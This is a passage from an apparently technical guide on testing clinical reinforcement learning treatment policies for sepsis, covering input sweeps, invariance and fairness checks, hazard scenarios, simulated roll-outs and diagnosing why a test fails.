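K-means, the usual clustering method, assigns a patient to the cluster whose centre is nearest across all inputs. Suppose a patient's squared distance is 30 from her own cluster's centre and 34 from another centre whose MAP is one standard deviation lower. Lowering her MAP by δ standard deviations reduces the difference of 4 by 2δ, so she changes cluster only when δ exceeds 2. If a standard deviation is 15 mmHg, her MAP must fall by more than 30 mmHg, so a sweep from 75 to 50 produces no response.

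If systolic and diastolic pressure fall by the same number of standard deviations, and the cluster centres are also one standard deviation apart on each, the difference shrinks three times as fast, so a fall of 10 mmHg is enough. Changing only some of the blood pressure inputs can therefore make a clustered policy appear unresponsive to blood pressure.

When the dose does jump, the tester can't be sure that blood pressure is the reason. The patients in the new cluster may also be older or have worse kidney function, and the recommendation suits them as a group. The clusters are also unstable. Gottesman and colleagues built a policy on 100 clusters, then repeated the process four times from different random starting points. The new policies agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices. A tester who sweeps an input through one clustered policy therefore learns little about the policy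 the same method would produce if someone ran it again.

A policy may also fail to respond to a changed input because it has no other treatment to choose. Liu and colleagues' program can't recommend a treatment in a cluster where clinicians never gave it, and clinicians seldom gave vasopressors to patients who did not meet the definition of sepsis. Before recording that a policy did not respond, the tester should check which treatments it could have chosen.

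Policies that read a patient's history raise a different problem. *Reinforcement Learning and Its Clinical Applications Within Healthcare*, a 2025 review, describes one for sepsis and low blood pressure, the Deep Attention Q-Network. The tester has to decide which time points to edit. If a patient's last four MAP values were all 75, at least three edited histories end at 55:

- 75, 75, 75, 55 is a sudden fall
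- 70, 65, 60, 55 is a steady decline
- 55, 55, 55, 55 is low pressure throughout.

The sudden fall could be a faulty reading, so a cautious policy might reasonably respond less to it. Low pressure throughout is rare in an untreated patient, because clinicians would normally have acted hours earlier. The steady decline is the best main test, and the others can be used for comparison. If the policy has a separate input for the trend, the tester must recalculate it to match. Past doses should stay as recorded. Liu and colleagues' policy takes the previous 12 hours of fluid and vasopressor into account, so changing those during a MAP sweep would test two expectations at once.

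### Comparing recorded patients of different severity

Many studies check direction by grouping recorded patients by severity and comparing the recommendations for each group, without changing any inputs. The best-known result of this type is Gottesman and colleagues' 2018 finding that their policies recommended minimal treatment for patients with very high SOFA scores.

A small calculation illustrates their explanation. Suppose survival earns +100 and death −100, and 60% of the sickest patients die despite full treatment. The value of treating them is then −20. No equally sick patient in the records went untreated, so the program's estimate for no treatment has to come from elsewhere, perhaps from milder patients, 90% of whom survived without treatment. That estimate would be +80, so the program prefers no treatment, and the records contain no untreated patients this sick who could correct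 the mistake.

Liu and colleagues describe a second cause of the same error. If a cluster mixes very sick patients with healthier ones, the healthier patients receive less treatment and survive more often, so the program learns to give everyone in the cluster the smaller dose. They reduced this problem by grouping patients on combinations of inputs that correlate with treatment and outcome. The resulting policy gave more fluid and vasopressor in septic shock than in milder illness, as clinicians do, but chose the highest vasopressor doses less often than clinicians did.

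The sickest patients are still worth checking in newer policies. *medDreamer* (2025) compares its sepsis policy with clinicians in three SOFA bands. The policy used more vasopressor at high SOFA, as expected, but among patients with a score of 15 or more, it never recommended a higher dose than the clinicians had given. The comparison doesn't show whether this is sensible restraint or a weaker form of the 2018 error. Tan and colleagues also split their policy's recommendations by initial SOFA score, but into only two groups, which could hide a reversal among the very sickest. A pattern found in one policy may also not persist after retraining, since Lu and colleagues found in 2020 that their policy was sensitive to all the design choices they examined.

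Gross proposed asking more specifically how likely the benchmark sepsis model's policy is to withhold vasopressors from a patient with low blood pressure. The software could compute this probability exactly, but the study didn't do so. The three most common recommendations, which cover 67.7% of the model's states, don't include a vasopressor. If about a quarter of the states have low blood pressure, these figures would be consistent with a policy that gives vasopressors in all of those states or in none of them.

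Comparing recorded patients with and without low MAP can't replace editing the input, because the two groups also differ in many other ways. For example, a policy might ignore MAP and recommend a vasopressor with probability 0.1 + 0.5L, where L is 1 if lactate is raised and 0 otherwise. Suppose, as in the earlier example of conditional shuffling, that lactate is raised in 90% of patients with low MAP and in 40% of the others. The average probability is then 0.55 for patients with low MAP and 0.30 for the rest. The policy would appear to respond to MAP as expected, but a sweep of MAP would show no response.

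A policy may also correctly recommend more fluid when a patient's MAP falls, yet give less on average to patients with low MAP because many of them have already had several litres. Comparing recorded patients has the advantage of using only real cases, and it shows what a hospital would see on its wards. To find out which input causes the pattern, the tester has to edit the inputs of one patient at a time.

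### Four hazards for the AI Clinician

The most thorough published check of this kind on a sepsis policy also uses recorded patients. In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) worked with clinical experts to define four situations in which a treatment would be hazardous because it gave too little or too much fluid or vasopressor. They counted how often clinicians and the AI Clinician chose the hazardous treatment at 984,269 decision points from MIMIC-III. Two of the definitions use central venous pressure (CVP), which is measured near the heart and roughly indicates how full the circulation is.

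| Scenario | Patient | Hazardous treatment | Decision points with such a patient | Clinicians chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | MAP below 55 | no vasopressor and at most 20 mL of fluid per hour | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| B | MAP above 95 | over 0.65 µg/kg/min of vasopressor | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| C | MAP at most 55, CVP at most 5 | no fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
| D | MAP at least 75, CVP at least 15, over 10 L of fluid accumulated | over 240 mL of fluid per hour | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

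Clinicians made 21,489 hazardous decisions in total, or 2.2% of all decision points. The original AI Clinician made 20,079, about 7% fewer. (The clinicians' four counts add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more than the reported total. Some decisions may fit two scenarios, but it could also be a misprint.)

Because medicine has no agreed cut-off for low or high blood pressure, the researchers repeated the comparison over a range of thresholds. The policy made significantly fewer hazardous choices than clinicians in scenarios A, B and D, but not in C. The p-values are hard to trust because the statistical test treats every decision point as independent, even though points from the same stay resemble each other and the clinicians and the policy were deciding about the same patients.

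Clinicians' decisions are also an imperfect standard for judging the policy. Clinicians left more than half of the patients in scenario A almost untreated, and those patients tended to have low SOFA scores and low lactate. Festor and colleagues suggest that doctors may have tolerated low blood pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. Some patients near the end of life probably also remained in the data despite efforts to exclude them. A policy that leaves fewer patients almost untreated than clinicians did may be safer, or it may be treating patients whom doctors had good reason to leave alone.

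The researchers then retrained the policy, subtracting 30 points from the reward whenever a clinician in the training data had made one of the hazardous decisions. They chose this penalty by trial and error. The new policy made 18,929 hazardous recommendations, 12% fewer than clinicians but only about 6% fewer than the original policy. Clustering may partly explain why a penalty aimed directly at these decisions had such a small effect, since a clustered policy has to give the same treatment to two patients in the same cluster even if one has a MAP of 54 and the other a MAP of 60.

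Retraining lowered the policy's estimated value from 99.5 to 90, compared with 0 for clinicians. Festor and colleagues take this as evidence that the policy became safer with little loss of performance. They also note that some fall was inevitable, because the new reward includes the penalties. But with the AI Clinician's usual rewards of +100 and −100, a value of 99.5 would mean that nearly every patient survived, and a value of 0 that about half of the clinicians' patients died. Neither is believable, so we can't use the difference of 9.5 to estimate how many more or fewer patients would survive under the retrained policy.

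Hazard scenarios and sweeps find different faults. In the invented sweep, the policy recommends 0.05 µg/kg/min at a MAP of 50, a quarter of the dose it recommends at 55. Scenario A misses this wrong-way step because it only flags patients who get no vasopressor. A policy that recommended no vasopressor and no fluid at every pressure would have no wrong-way steps, but it would fail scenario A for every patient.

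### Following the patient after a changed treatment

A directional test covers a single decision, and a policy can move in the right direction because of a false prediction about what happens next. *Trajectory Inspection* (Ji, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to check those predictions. It applies to policies like the AI Clinician, for which the program first learns a model of how patients change under each treatment. Starting from a real patient's state, the tester lets the policy choose a treatment, draws the next state from the model, and repeats these steps until the simulated stay ends. A clinician then compares several of these simulated stays, or roll-outs, with the patient's actual medical notes.

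Reading notes takes time, so Ji and colleagues selected cases where a fault seemed likely. They looked for states where the policy recommended much heavier treatment than clinicians usually gave, and for patients whose predicted outcomes were far better than their real ones. They applied the method to a replication of the AI Clinician with 20,090 intensive-care admissions and described one patient of each kind.

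The first patient was a woman recovering well from heart bypass surgery. Her doctors had largely stopped fluids and vasopressors and were giving drugs to remove excess fluid. The policy recommended 848 mL of fluid over four hours and 0.13 µg/kg/min of vasopressor. In two of the five roll-outs she left intensive care within four hours of starting this treatment, and in most of the five she was still on a vasopressor when she left. Doctors would normally wean a patient off the drug and observe her before she left. Her simulated blood pressure also hardly changed after the vasopressor, which in reality acts within half an hour.

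The second patient had advanced lung cancer and died after he, his family and his doctors decided against further aggressive treatment. All five roll-outs predicted that he would be alive after 90 days, with only limited fluid and vasopressor. The policy had no information about the cancer.

The researchers acknowledge that two patients aren't enough to show that a policy is faulty, so they used the cases to decide what to check in the full dataset. They found three problems.

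- **Small samples.** Clinicians had given the first patient's recommended treatment only 6 times in 632 visits to that state, and all six patients survived. With the most common treatment, 148 of 161 survived, or 92%. The program preferred the treatment with the perfect record. But if true survival were 92% either way, six patients in a row would all survive about 60% of the time.
- **Early endings.** The records stop after 20 time steps, and the program treats everyone still in intensive care at that point as if their stay had ended. To match the total number of endings, the model overestimates the chance of leaving at earlier steps.
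- **Discharge on vasopressors.** Among roll-outs that ended in discharge and survival, 52.8% had the patient on a vasopressor in the last window, compared with 4.9% of the real stays used for training. The data record only the highest dose in each four-hour window, so a patient who came off the drug early in the window still appears to be on it.

The small-sample problem was widespread. In the 100 states where clinicians had most rarely chosen the policy's treatment, usual care included no vasopressor in 99, but the policy recommended one in 87. The policy thus recommended heavy treatment for patients to whom clinicians usually gave no vasopressor, whereas the 2018 policies recommended minimal treatment for the very sick. Both errors can come from overvaluing treatment choices that clinicians rarely made. A sweep from mild to severe illness could therefore find too much treatment for mild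 illness and too little for severe illness.

Roll-outs come from a model trained on the same records as the policy, so a believable roll-out is only weak evidence that the treatment would work, while an unbelievable one is more informative. Ji and colleagues also ran the model with the clinicians' own treatment choices, which should have produced simulated stays as long as the real ones. The simulated stays were too short, which showed that the model was at fault and not only the policy.

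More recent studies change the treatments in a recorded stay and estimate what would have followed. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this for insulin doses in diabetes. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) starts from a catastrophic sepsis case and samples 200 alternative courses for each number of permitted treatment changes. As a useful check on the method, the sampled patients deteriorate as the real one did when no changes are allowed. When more changes are allowed, more of the sampled patients return to normal vital signs, even though the researchers chose an unfavourable model from the range their uncertainty allowed.

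A tester can combine a sweep with roll-outs if the policy comes with a model of how patients change. In the invented example, the tester would start one set of roll-outs from the record with a MAP of 55 and another from the record with a MAP of 50. If the simulated patients at 50 recover within hours on a quarter of the dose, the model's prediction is wrong, and the tester would next count how many real patients with a MAP near 50 received a dose that low.

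## Checking that irrelevant inputs leave the recommendation unchanged

Directional tests cover the inputs that should change a dose. Invariance tests cover those that should not, such as the day of the week.

### How a policy comes to use an irrelevant input

A learning program picks up any pattern that helps predict the reward, even one with no medical basis. Some irrelevant inputs indicate how sick the patient is. *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) compared blood tests from different hours of the day at two Boston hospitals. Of the patients with a normal white blood cell count at 4 am, 85.4% were alive three years later, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 pm. Doctors generally saw only sick patients in the middle of the night, so the hour of the test gave information about the patient's health beyond the test result.

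Other inputs reflect a hospital's habits. If the weekend team starts vasopressors earlier than the weekday team, a program that stays close to recorded care may recommend them more readily at weekends. Data processing can create patterns too. If the designers replace every missing lactate with the average, 1.83, that exact number marks patients whose doctors saw no need for the test, much as the age of 38 marked high earners in Kaur and colleagues' experiment.

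These links break when practice changes. Suppose 20% of patients are in shock, and doctors order a lactate test for 80% of them and for 20% of the others. Half of the patients with an order are then in shock, compared with 6% of those without one. If the hospital starts testing everyone, only 20% of patients with an order are in shock, but a policy trained on the old records still responds to each order as if the patient had a 50% chance of being in shock. Evaluating the policy on other patients from the old records won't reveal the problem, because the link holds for them too. Zhao warns that a treatment policy validated in one hospital may fail in another that documents care or staffs its wards differently.

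Testers can look for this kind of dependence in three ways.

| Test | Needs retraining | What it detects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the input in the finished policy | no | a response in the policy that a hospital would use | the same information reaching the policy through other inputs |
| Add a random decoy input | yes | how much influence training gives to an input that carries no information | whether a larger influence is clinically justified |
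| Remove the input | yes | whether training without it leads to different recommendations | dependence that other inputs take over |

### Switching the weekend flag

The invented policy recommends a vasopressor when p = 0.1 + 0.5M + 0.1L + 0.2MW is at least 0.5. The weekend flag W should not affect the recommendation. To check this, the tester switches W for every patient, keeps MAP and lactate the same, and runs the policy again.

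| Patients | Flip rate | Mean size of the change in p | Mean change with its sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 0% | 0.04 | +0.016 |
| MAP below 65 | 0% | 0.20 | +0.08 |
| MAP 65 or above | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The signed averages are smaller because the rises in weekday patients partly cancel the falls in weekend ones.

The tester has to set a limit on acceptable change before running the test and apply it to subgroups as well as to all patients together. With a limit of 0.05, this policy passes for all patients together but fails badly for those with low MAP. The flag's Shapley value had already pointed to that group.

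If an input has more than two values, the tester has to try more than one change. For the hour of admission, the tester can try all 24 hours and record the largest difference between any two outputs. Any other inputs that encode the same fact have to change as well. For example, if the record contains both a weekend flag and the day of the week, changing only the flag could mark a Tuesday as a weekend.

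### What a flip rate of zero proves

For the invented policy, the zero is exact, because its four kinds of patient, each on a weekday and at a weekend, cover every possible case. A real policy with dozens of continuous inputs has too many possible patients to check, so the tester has to use a sample. If the true flip rate is f, the chance of seeing no flips in n independent patients is (1 − f)ⁿ. The largest f that is still reasonably compatible with no flips in 300 patients solves

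(1 − f)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

which gives f = 0.00994, or about 1%. This is the 95% upper bound, and 3/n is a good shortcut for it. A hospital that treats 2,000 sepsis patients a year could still see about 20 of them get a different recommendation because of the day of the week.

The bound is weaker for subgroups. If 60 of the 300 patients have low MAP and none of their recommendations flip, the true flip rate in that group could still be as high as 4.9%. The tester needs about 3,000 patients from any given group to bring the bound for that group down to 0.1%.

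The patients also have to be independent. Windows from the same stay resemble each other, so 300 patients with 13 time windows each provide much less information than 3,900 independent windows would, and dividing 3 by 3,900 gives a bound (0.08%) that is too low. It is safer to count patients and record whether each one had a flip in any window. The 1% bound then applies to the share of patients with at least one flip. It covers only patients like those in the sample, and only the change that the tester made.

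### Adding a random decoy

A decoy is an input that the tester knows is useless and adds to the data before training a new policy. The easiest way to make one for the weekend flag is to copy the flag and shuffle the copies among patients, so that each patient gets another patient's whole series. The decoy then varies during a stay as the real flag does but has no connection with the patient. After training, the tester measures the decoy's permutation importance, and any score above zero shows how much an input can influence the policy by accident.

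The weekend flag scored 0.017 in the earlier ranking. If the decoys score between 0.001 and 0.006, the program probably learned the weekend effect from a real pattern in the records. If some decoys reach 0.02, an effect of this size could be an accident of training. With 20 decoys in one training run, a flag as uninformative as the decoys would outscore all of them only about once in 21 runs. However, adding 20 inputs to a list of 46 may change what the program learns, so several runs with two or three decoys each are a reasonable compromise.

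Comparing the weekend input's score with the decoys' scores helps to distinguish a link in the data from noise in the training. Even if the weekend input scores no higher than the decoys, the finished policy still has a problem, because it adds 0.20 to the probability for patients with low MAP on a Saturday. A higher score alone doesn't prove a fault, since lactate should outscore the decoys too. If decoys regularly rank above inputs that should matter, the training method itself is unreliable.

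### Removing the input and retraining

The third option is to train a new policy without the suspect input and count how many recommendations differ from the original policy's. Retraining changes some recommendations even when the inputs stay the same, so this count needs a baseline. Policies rebuilt with Gottesman and colleagues' clustering method matched the first on only 26% of choices, so if removing an input changed 70% of the recommendations, that change could come from retraining alone. The tester should retrain several times with the input and several times without it, then compare the disagreement within each set of policies with the disagreement between the sets.

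If removing an input makes no difference, the program may not have used it, or other inputs may supply the same information. Suppose the designers drop the weekend flag from the invented policy, but the records still show whether the patient had a routine blood test that day. On weekdays 90% of patients have one, and at weekends 20% do. Weekend patients then make up 77% of those without a routine test and 9% of those with one. A retrained policy that matched the old one on average would add about 0.15 to the probability for low-MAP patients without a test and about 0.02 for those with one. Roughly two thirds of the weekend effect would remain, now produced by the blood test input, and changing the weekend flag could not reveal it because the flag is no longer an input.

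To check for this, the tester can train a simple model to predict the removed input from the remaining ones. If the model does no better than guessing, the other inputs probably don't carry the information. If it accurately predicts whether it is the weekend, the tester should run invariance tests on the inputs the model relies on.

Removing an input can also introduce an error if the input is a confounder, as the day of the week was in the invented hospital records.

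### The record of care as an input

Inputs that describe what staff did need this check most. The record includes which tests doctors ordered, when they ordered them and how often nurses wrote notes, and a policy can learn from this information even if nobody meant it to.

Agniel and colleagues' study remains the main evidence of how informative this activity is. It covered 272 common laboratory tests and 669,452 patients, using data from 2001 to 2006. For 233 of the tests (86%), having an order for the test was significantly associated with survival, whatever the result. Patients with an order were more likely to die for 211 of these tests and less likely to die for the other 22, including routine check-up tests such as cholesterol.

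Agniel and colleagues then predicted survival from either a test's result or its timing, meaning the hour, the day of the week and the gap since the previous test of the same kind. For 174 tests, the result, the timing or both improved on a prediction from age, sex and race alone. Timing predicted survival better than the result did for 118 of these tests (68%), including creatinine, bilirubin and platelets, which all contribute to the SOFA score. For lactate, the result was more informative than the timing, and using both was better still.

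These figures don't transfer directly to a sepsis policy. Most of the patients were not in intensive care, where early-morning blood tests are often routine, and part of the link between the hour and survival came from the difference between inpatients and outpatients. The study was also about prognosis, not the choice of treatment. But sicker patients generally have more data. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) studied 10,000 patients who had anaesthesia and found that those with severe illness had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy ones.

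Information about the pattern of testing can reach a policy even when the designers leave out the time of each test. Policies usually carry the last result forward until the next one arrives. Suppose a patient's lactate falls steadily from 4 to 2 over 12 hours. If doctors measure it only at the start and the end, the four-hourly record reads 4, 4, 4, 2. If they measure it every four hours, it reads 4, 3.3, 2.7, 2. The same patient appears to recover suddenly in the first record and gradually in the second. Filling the gaps with a statistical model doesn't fully solve this. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* used such a model and found that some information about the pattern of testing remained accessible afterwards.

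The reward can add to the problem. Xu and colleagues' reward functions give recent results more weight, so if doctors order more tests after starting a vasopressor, the program might learn to favour the drug even when patients haven't improved.

Some useful edits for testing these inputs are:

- switch a missing-value flag from "measured" to "carried forward", and keep the value itself the same
- replace a filled-in average of 1.83 with 1.80, a difference with no clinical meaning
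- move a patient's whole stay by 12 hours, so that the clock time changes but every interval stays the same
- delete a result that merely repeats the previous one, then rebuild the record with the policy's own filling rule.

### What studies of policies have found

Studies of treatment policies have mostly measured whether information about testing raises a policy's estimated value. In *Missingness as Stability*, Fleming, Jeyapragasan and colleagues (2019) trained policies to dose heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, on records of 8,983 intensive-care patients. They first found that clotting times were more stable when doctors had not ordered certain other tests. For example, the median change was 32.7 seconds without a bilirubin test and 36.2 seconds with one. They then compared a policy trained with missing-value flags to one trained without them. On one importance sampling estimator,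 the flags raised the value from −2.155 to −2.049, but the estimates varied by about 0.25 between splits of the data. The value was also higher with the flags on the other three estimators, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

Liang, Pan and Xiong (2026) report a much larger gain for a sepsis policy in *Learning Dynamic Representations and Policies from Multimodal Clinical Time-Series with Informative Missingness*. They deliberately gave the policy information about how often staff took measurements and wrote notes. Its estimated value on MIMIC-III was 0.679, compared with 0.507 for a baseline without this information and 0.528 for clinicians, on a scale where survival scores +1 and death −1. The advantage over clinicians was smaller (0.604 against 0.534) in eICU, a database from many American hospitals that has no notes.

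The higher value might mean that the policy identifies sick patients sooner, or that it has learned one hospital's routines. Learning the routines would raise the estimate just as much, because the test patients came from the same hospital. An invariance test could help distinguish these explanations. The tester would keep a patient's measurements fixed, add two nursing notes that contain nothing new, and see whether the recommended vasopressor dose changes.

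Few studies appear to test directly whether a reinforcement learning policy's recommendations stay the same when an irrelevant input changes. Ren and Liao did, measuring how far an irrelevant change moved their policies' doses. Fleming and colleagues compared the values of their two policies but not how often the policies recommended different doses, so even a significant gain in value would not have shown which patients' treatment depended on the flags.

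### When dependence on testing is useful

Agniel and colleagues argue that researchers should not treat the effects of hospital processes as noise. A doctor who orders a test at 4 am is drawing on experience and a bedside examination that may not be recorded anywhere else. If a policy ignores the order, it may miss the only sign that a patient is getting worse.

This argument is strongest when the policy lacks a measurement that the doctor had, and when the link between the order and the patient's condition is stable. The tester can check stability by comparing hospitals, shifts and years, or the months before and after a change in testing rules. If a lactate order is associated with severe illness in one hospital and with routine admission in another, a policy that relies on it is unsafe to move between the two.

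The policy's own advice can also weaken the link between how often a patient is measured and how ill they are. Suppose it recommends a vasopressor, and the nurses then monitor the patient more closely, as they should. If the policy treats frequent measurements as a sign of severe illness, it may recommend a higher dose four hours later, although the patient's condition hasn't changed. The training records contain no examples of this loop because no policy was advising the staff when the data were collected.

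The age of a test result is a legitimate input. A lactate from ten minutes ago is better evidence than one from ten hours ago, so a policy should rely less on the older one. As the lactate gets older, the recommendation should move towards what the policy would recommend for the same patient with lactate unknown. A tester can check this by varying the age of the result. If the dose instead rises steadily with the result's age, whatever the lactate value, the policy is probably using that age as a sign of something else. By contrast, if the dose changes when the tester shifts the whole stay by 12 hours, that should count as a fault unless the expectation sheet gives a reason for it.

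### Sex, ethnicity and insurance

Hospitals have ethical and often legal reasons to want recommendations that don't depend on sex, ethnicity or insurance. The obvious test is to switch one of these attributes and hold every other input fixed. This detects a direct effect, such as a lower recommended dose whenever the patient is recorded as female.

The same test misses indirect effects. *Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Data Preprocessing* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines a 12-week programme for people at risk of harm from opioids. Each week, a reinforcement learning policy gave each patient a short recorded call, a longer recorded call or 20 minutes with a live counsellor, based partly on the pain the patient reported. The paper cites evidence that Hispanic Americans often report fewer pain conditions than other groups despite greater sensitivity to pain.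 A policy that never sees ethnicity could therefore still give them less time with counsellors.

Suppose that Hispanic patients report one point less than other patients with the same pain, and that the policy offers a live call at 6 or above. A Hispanic patient who reports 5 gets a recorded call. Switching the ethnicity on the record does not change the recommendation, so the policy passes the simple test. Wang and colleagues use a stricter standard called counterfactual fairness, which requires the policy to make the same decision it would have made if the patient had belonged to another group and all the consequences had followed. This patient would then have reported 6 and received the live call, so the policy fails.

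Over several weeks, the calculation also has to include how earlier calls affect later pain and drug use. It depends on a causal model that the tester can't fully check, in this example on the assumption that the difference is exactly one point.

Full counterfactual fairness can be clinically wrong. If a female patient had been male, she would probably have weighed more, and the sepsis guideline doses initial fluid by weight, so a policy that follows the guideline would fail the test. Even the simple test of switching only the attribute can count a correct recommendation as a failure when the attribute helps to interpret a measurement. For example, a man and a woman with the same creatinine may need different doses of a drug that the kidneys clear. The clinicians therefore have to decide how each attribute may affect the recommendation. They might allow sex to affect it through weight, for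 example, but not through underreported pain.

Insurance has no physiological effect, so changing it should not alter the policy's recommendation in intensive care, but some edits create unusual records. Most people over 65 in the United States have Medicare, for example, so few records resemble that of an 80-year-old switched from Medicare to private insurance. Outside hospital, insurance may determine whether a patient can get a drug. A policy that needs to account for this should use the drug's availability and cost as inputs, since these can differ between patients with the same insurer.

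Papers on clinical policies rarely report the results of such switches. *Identifying Differential Patient Care Through Inverse Intent Inference* (2024), which applied reinforcement learning to sepsis records, leaves comparisons by gender, ethnicity and insurance to future work. *Feasibility-Guided Fair Adaptive Offline Reinforcement Learning for Medicaid Care Management* (2025) compares harm and estimated value between groups defined by age, race, sex and eligibility for public insurance, and publishes the weights that its policy gives to the most influential inputs. This policy is simple enough that the weights for an attribute directly show the effect of switching that attribute.

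Comparing groups doesn't isolate the effect of the attribute. Small groups also give imprecise comparisons, and Zhao cautions that "a noisy parity result is not evidence of equal effect." For example, by the earlier bound, if there are no flips among 30 patients from a minority group, the true flip rate could still be almost 10%.

### Non-clinical changes to patient messages

There is more published evidence on invariance for language models that give medical advice. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) tested nine kinds of edit to patients' written questions that left the medical facts unchanged. The edits included swapping or removing the patient's gender, adding typing errors or extra spaces, and rewriting the message in uncertain or colourful language. GPT-4, two sizes of Llama 3 and the medical model Palmyra-Med answered each version. The researchers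 then classified each answer by whether it advised the patient to manage at home, see a clinician, or get a test or other resource.

Language models can give different answers to the same message, so the researchers also ran the unedited messages several times. They counted only the changes beyond those seen in these repeat runs, in percentage points.

| Edit | Extra changes in advice on managing at home | Extra switches towards managing at home |
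|---|---|---|
| colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 |
| uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 |
| gender swapped | 7.8 | 5.2 |
| typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 (not significant) |
| extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 |

Overall accuracy on these messages did not change, so an evaluation based only on accuracy would have missed the problem. Women were more likely than men to be wrongly advised to stay at home. Removing gender from the messages did not remove the disparities. When the researchers had the models infer each patient's gender from the remaining text, the advice still differed between the inferred groups.

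Some of the edits may have changed more than style. A small Llama model wrote the gender, uncertain and colourful versions, and the colourful ones were 10% to 15% longer than the originals. The same model classified the answers, although the researchers manually assessed its work. All four models are now old, so these rates are weak evidence about current systems.

The results can't replace a test of a sepsis policy, because a language model takes in information differently. A sepsis policy usually reads a fixed list of numbers, so extra spaces and an anxious tone never reach it, and the tester knows every input that could affect the dose. A language model reads free text, and any feature of that text might affect its advice. The policy also learns from recorded treatments and outcomes rather than mainly from written language, so a weekend effect in it can come from the habits of a particular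 hospital, which the tester can look for in the records.

The baseline does carry over. Most policies return the same output for the same record, but Liang and colleagues' policy estimates the patient's condition and chooses a treatment partly at random, so the tester has to run each unedited record several times and compare how often the recommendation changes between those runs with how often it changes after an edit. That policy also reads clinical notes, so its test could include Gourabathina and colleagues' edits. For example, a tester could add a few typing errors to a nurse's note and check that the recommended vasopressor dose stays the same.

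## Finding why a test failed and what to change

An input test can fail for several reasons, and the failure alone doesn't show which one applies. In the invented sweep, the recommended vasopressor dose fell from 0.20 to 0.05 µg/kg/min as MAP dropped from 55 to 50 mmHg. A mistake in the test, too few patients with a MAP of 50 in the records, or a badly designed reward could each have caused that fall. Fixing one of these problems would probably not fix the others.

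### An order of checks

The table lists eight possible causes in the order to check them. Causes that are quick to check come first, along with those that can be mistaken for later ones. A unit error, for example, can look like almost any other cause on the list.

| Possible cause | Observation that confirms it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Data or unit error | values reaching the policy differ from the patient's chart, and correcting them removes the failure | correct the data; retrain if the training records had the error |
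| Impossible edit | the failure disappears when the tester edits linked measurements together or uses real patients with the tested value | correct the test and leave the policy alone |
| Unstable training | some retrained policies fail and others pass | change the training method or combine several policies |
| Thin data support | clinicians rarely gave the recommended treatment to such patients, and ruling out rare treatments removes the failure | limit rare treatments, or leave the decision to the clinician |
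| Confounding by indication | a treatment looks harmful overall, but less so among equally sick patients | adjust for severity during training |
| Badly chosen reward | the response changes after retraining with another reasonable reward | redesign the reward |
| Missing input | a fact outside the state helps to predict both the clinicians' treatment and the outcome | add it to the state |
| Reliance on a shortcut | every retrained policy responds to the irrelevant input, even for common kinds of patient | withhold the input from the policy, but use it in training if it is a confounder |

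To check the data, the tester compares a few real patients' charts with the numbers that enter the policy. A lactate of 2 mmol/L is about 18 mg/dL, so a policy trained on one unit and tested on the other would respond as if the patient's lactate were very different. The reward needs the same check. In Rhee's stroke study, part of the reward depended on a severity score at 24 hours, which was missing from about 80% of the records. For those patients, that part of the reward defaulted to zero and carried no information.

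To check for an impossible edit, the tester can look at real patients whose MAP was close to 50. If the policy recommends a suitably high dose for them, the edited record probably caused the failure.

### Unstable training

The third check requires retraining the policy several times on the same data. Each run uses a different random seed, a number that determines the program's random choices, such as a neural network's starting weights.

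The clustered policies that Gottesman and colleagues built in 2018 are an extreme case. Reruns with 100 clusters matched the original policy on only 26% of treatment choices, give or take 5 points. With 200 clusters, agreement with that policy fell to 14%.

Exact agreement is a strict measure, because a difference of one dose level counts as disagreement. For comparison, two policies choosing evenly at random among 25 treatments would agree 4% of the time.

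Lu and colleagues examined a neural network policy more systematically in 2020. They used records of 7,956 patients from MIMIC-III, covering the first 72 hours of intensive care in one-hour windows. They varied a baseline policy by changing one design choice at a time: whether the state included past doses, the length of the windows, the reward, the type of network that summarised the patient's history, and the random seed. In most settings they trained five policies and kept the one with the highest estimated value. They then compared how often each policy recommended each dose.

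| | Time points with no vasopressor | Time points with no fluid |
|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 84% | 60% |
| Baseline policy | 40% | 68% |
| Without past doses | 0% | 0.03% |
| With another history network | 23% | 61% |
| Baseline with different seeds | 27% to 48% | 61% to 75% |

Leaving out past doses had the largest effect, raising the average dose of both drugs. This result has a clear explanation and an obvious fix. It is less clear which of the two history networks to use, because both are standard designs and neither has a clinical advantage over the other.

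The seed has no clinical meaning, yet the share of time points at which the policy recommended the lowest vasopressor dose ranged from 5% to 34% across seeds. These policies had similar estimated values, so picking the best of five was close to picking one at random. Policies with long-term rewards varied even more. The comparisons add up recommendations over all patients. Two policies with the same totals could still treat individual patients differently, so disagreement about individual patients may be larger than the table suggests.

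Some errors were more consistent. The policies were five to seven times as likely as doctors to give a vasopressor to patients with a SOFA score below 5. They rarely gave the sickest patients the maximum dose of both drugs, though doctors often did. Both history networks overtreated the mildly ill, which suggests that the cause lies in the data or the reward. Lu and colleagues suspect that the policies were extrapolating beyond recorded care or adjusting poorly for severity.

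Testers should therefore repeat input tests on several retrained policies. If one in five fails, training is unstable. If all five fail in the same way, the tester can move on to the later checks. Even if all five pass, training may still produce faulty policies. If 30% of retrained policies have a fault, five reruns will include no faulty policy 17% of the time (0.7⁵), and ten will include none 3% of the time. The policy that a hospital plans to use must also pass, regardless of how the others perform.

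### Whether newer algorithms are steadier

Some results suggest improvement, although most of the evidence concerns estimated value. Sun and Tang used batch-constrained Q-learning, an algorithm that rules out treatments clinicians would be unlikely to choose, and trained with five seeds for each window length and setting. Policies with one-hour and two-hour windows had the best overall performance and stability, but only when the model of clinicians' choices was fixed before training. When they trained a neural network to model those choices alongside the policy, the pattern across window lengths changed. Knowing which algorithm was used is therefore not enough to predict how stable a policy will be.

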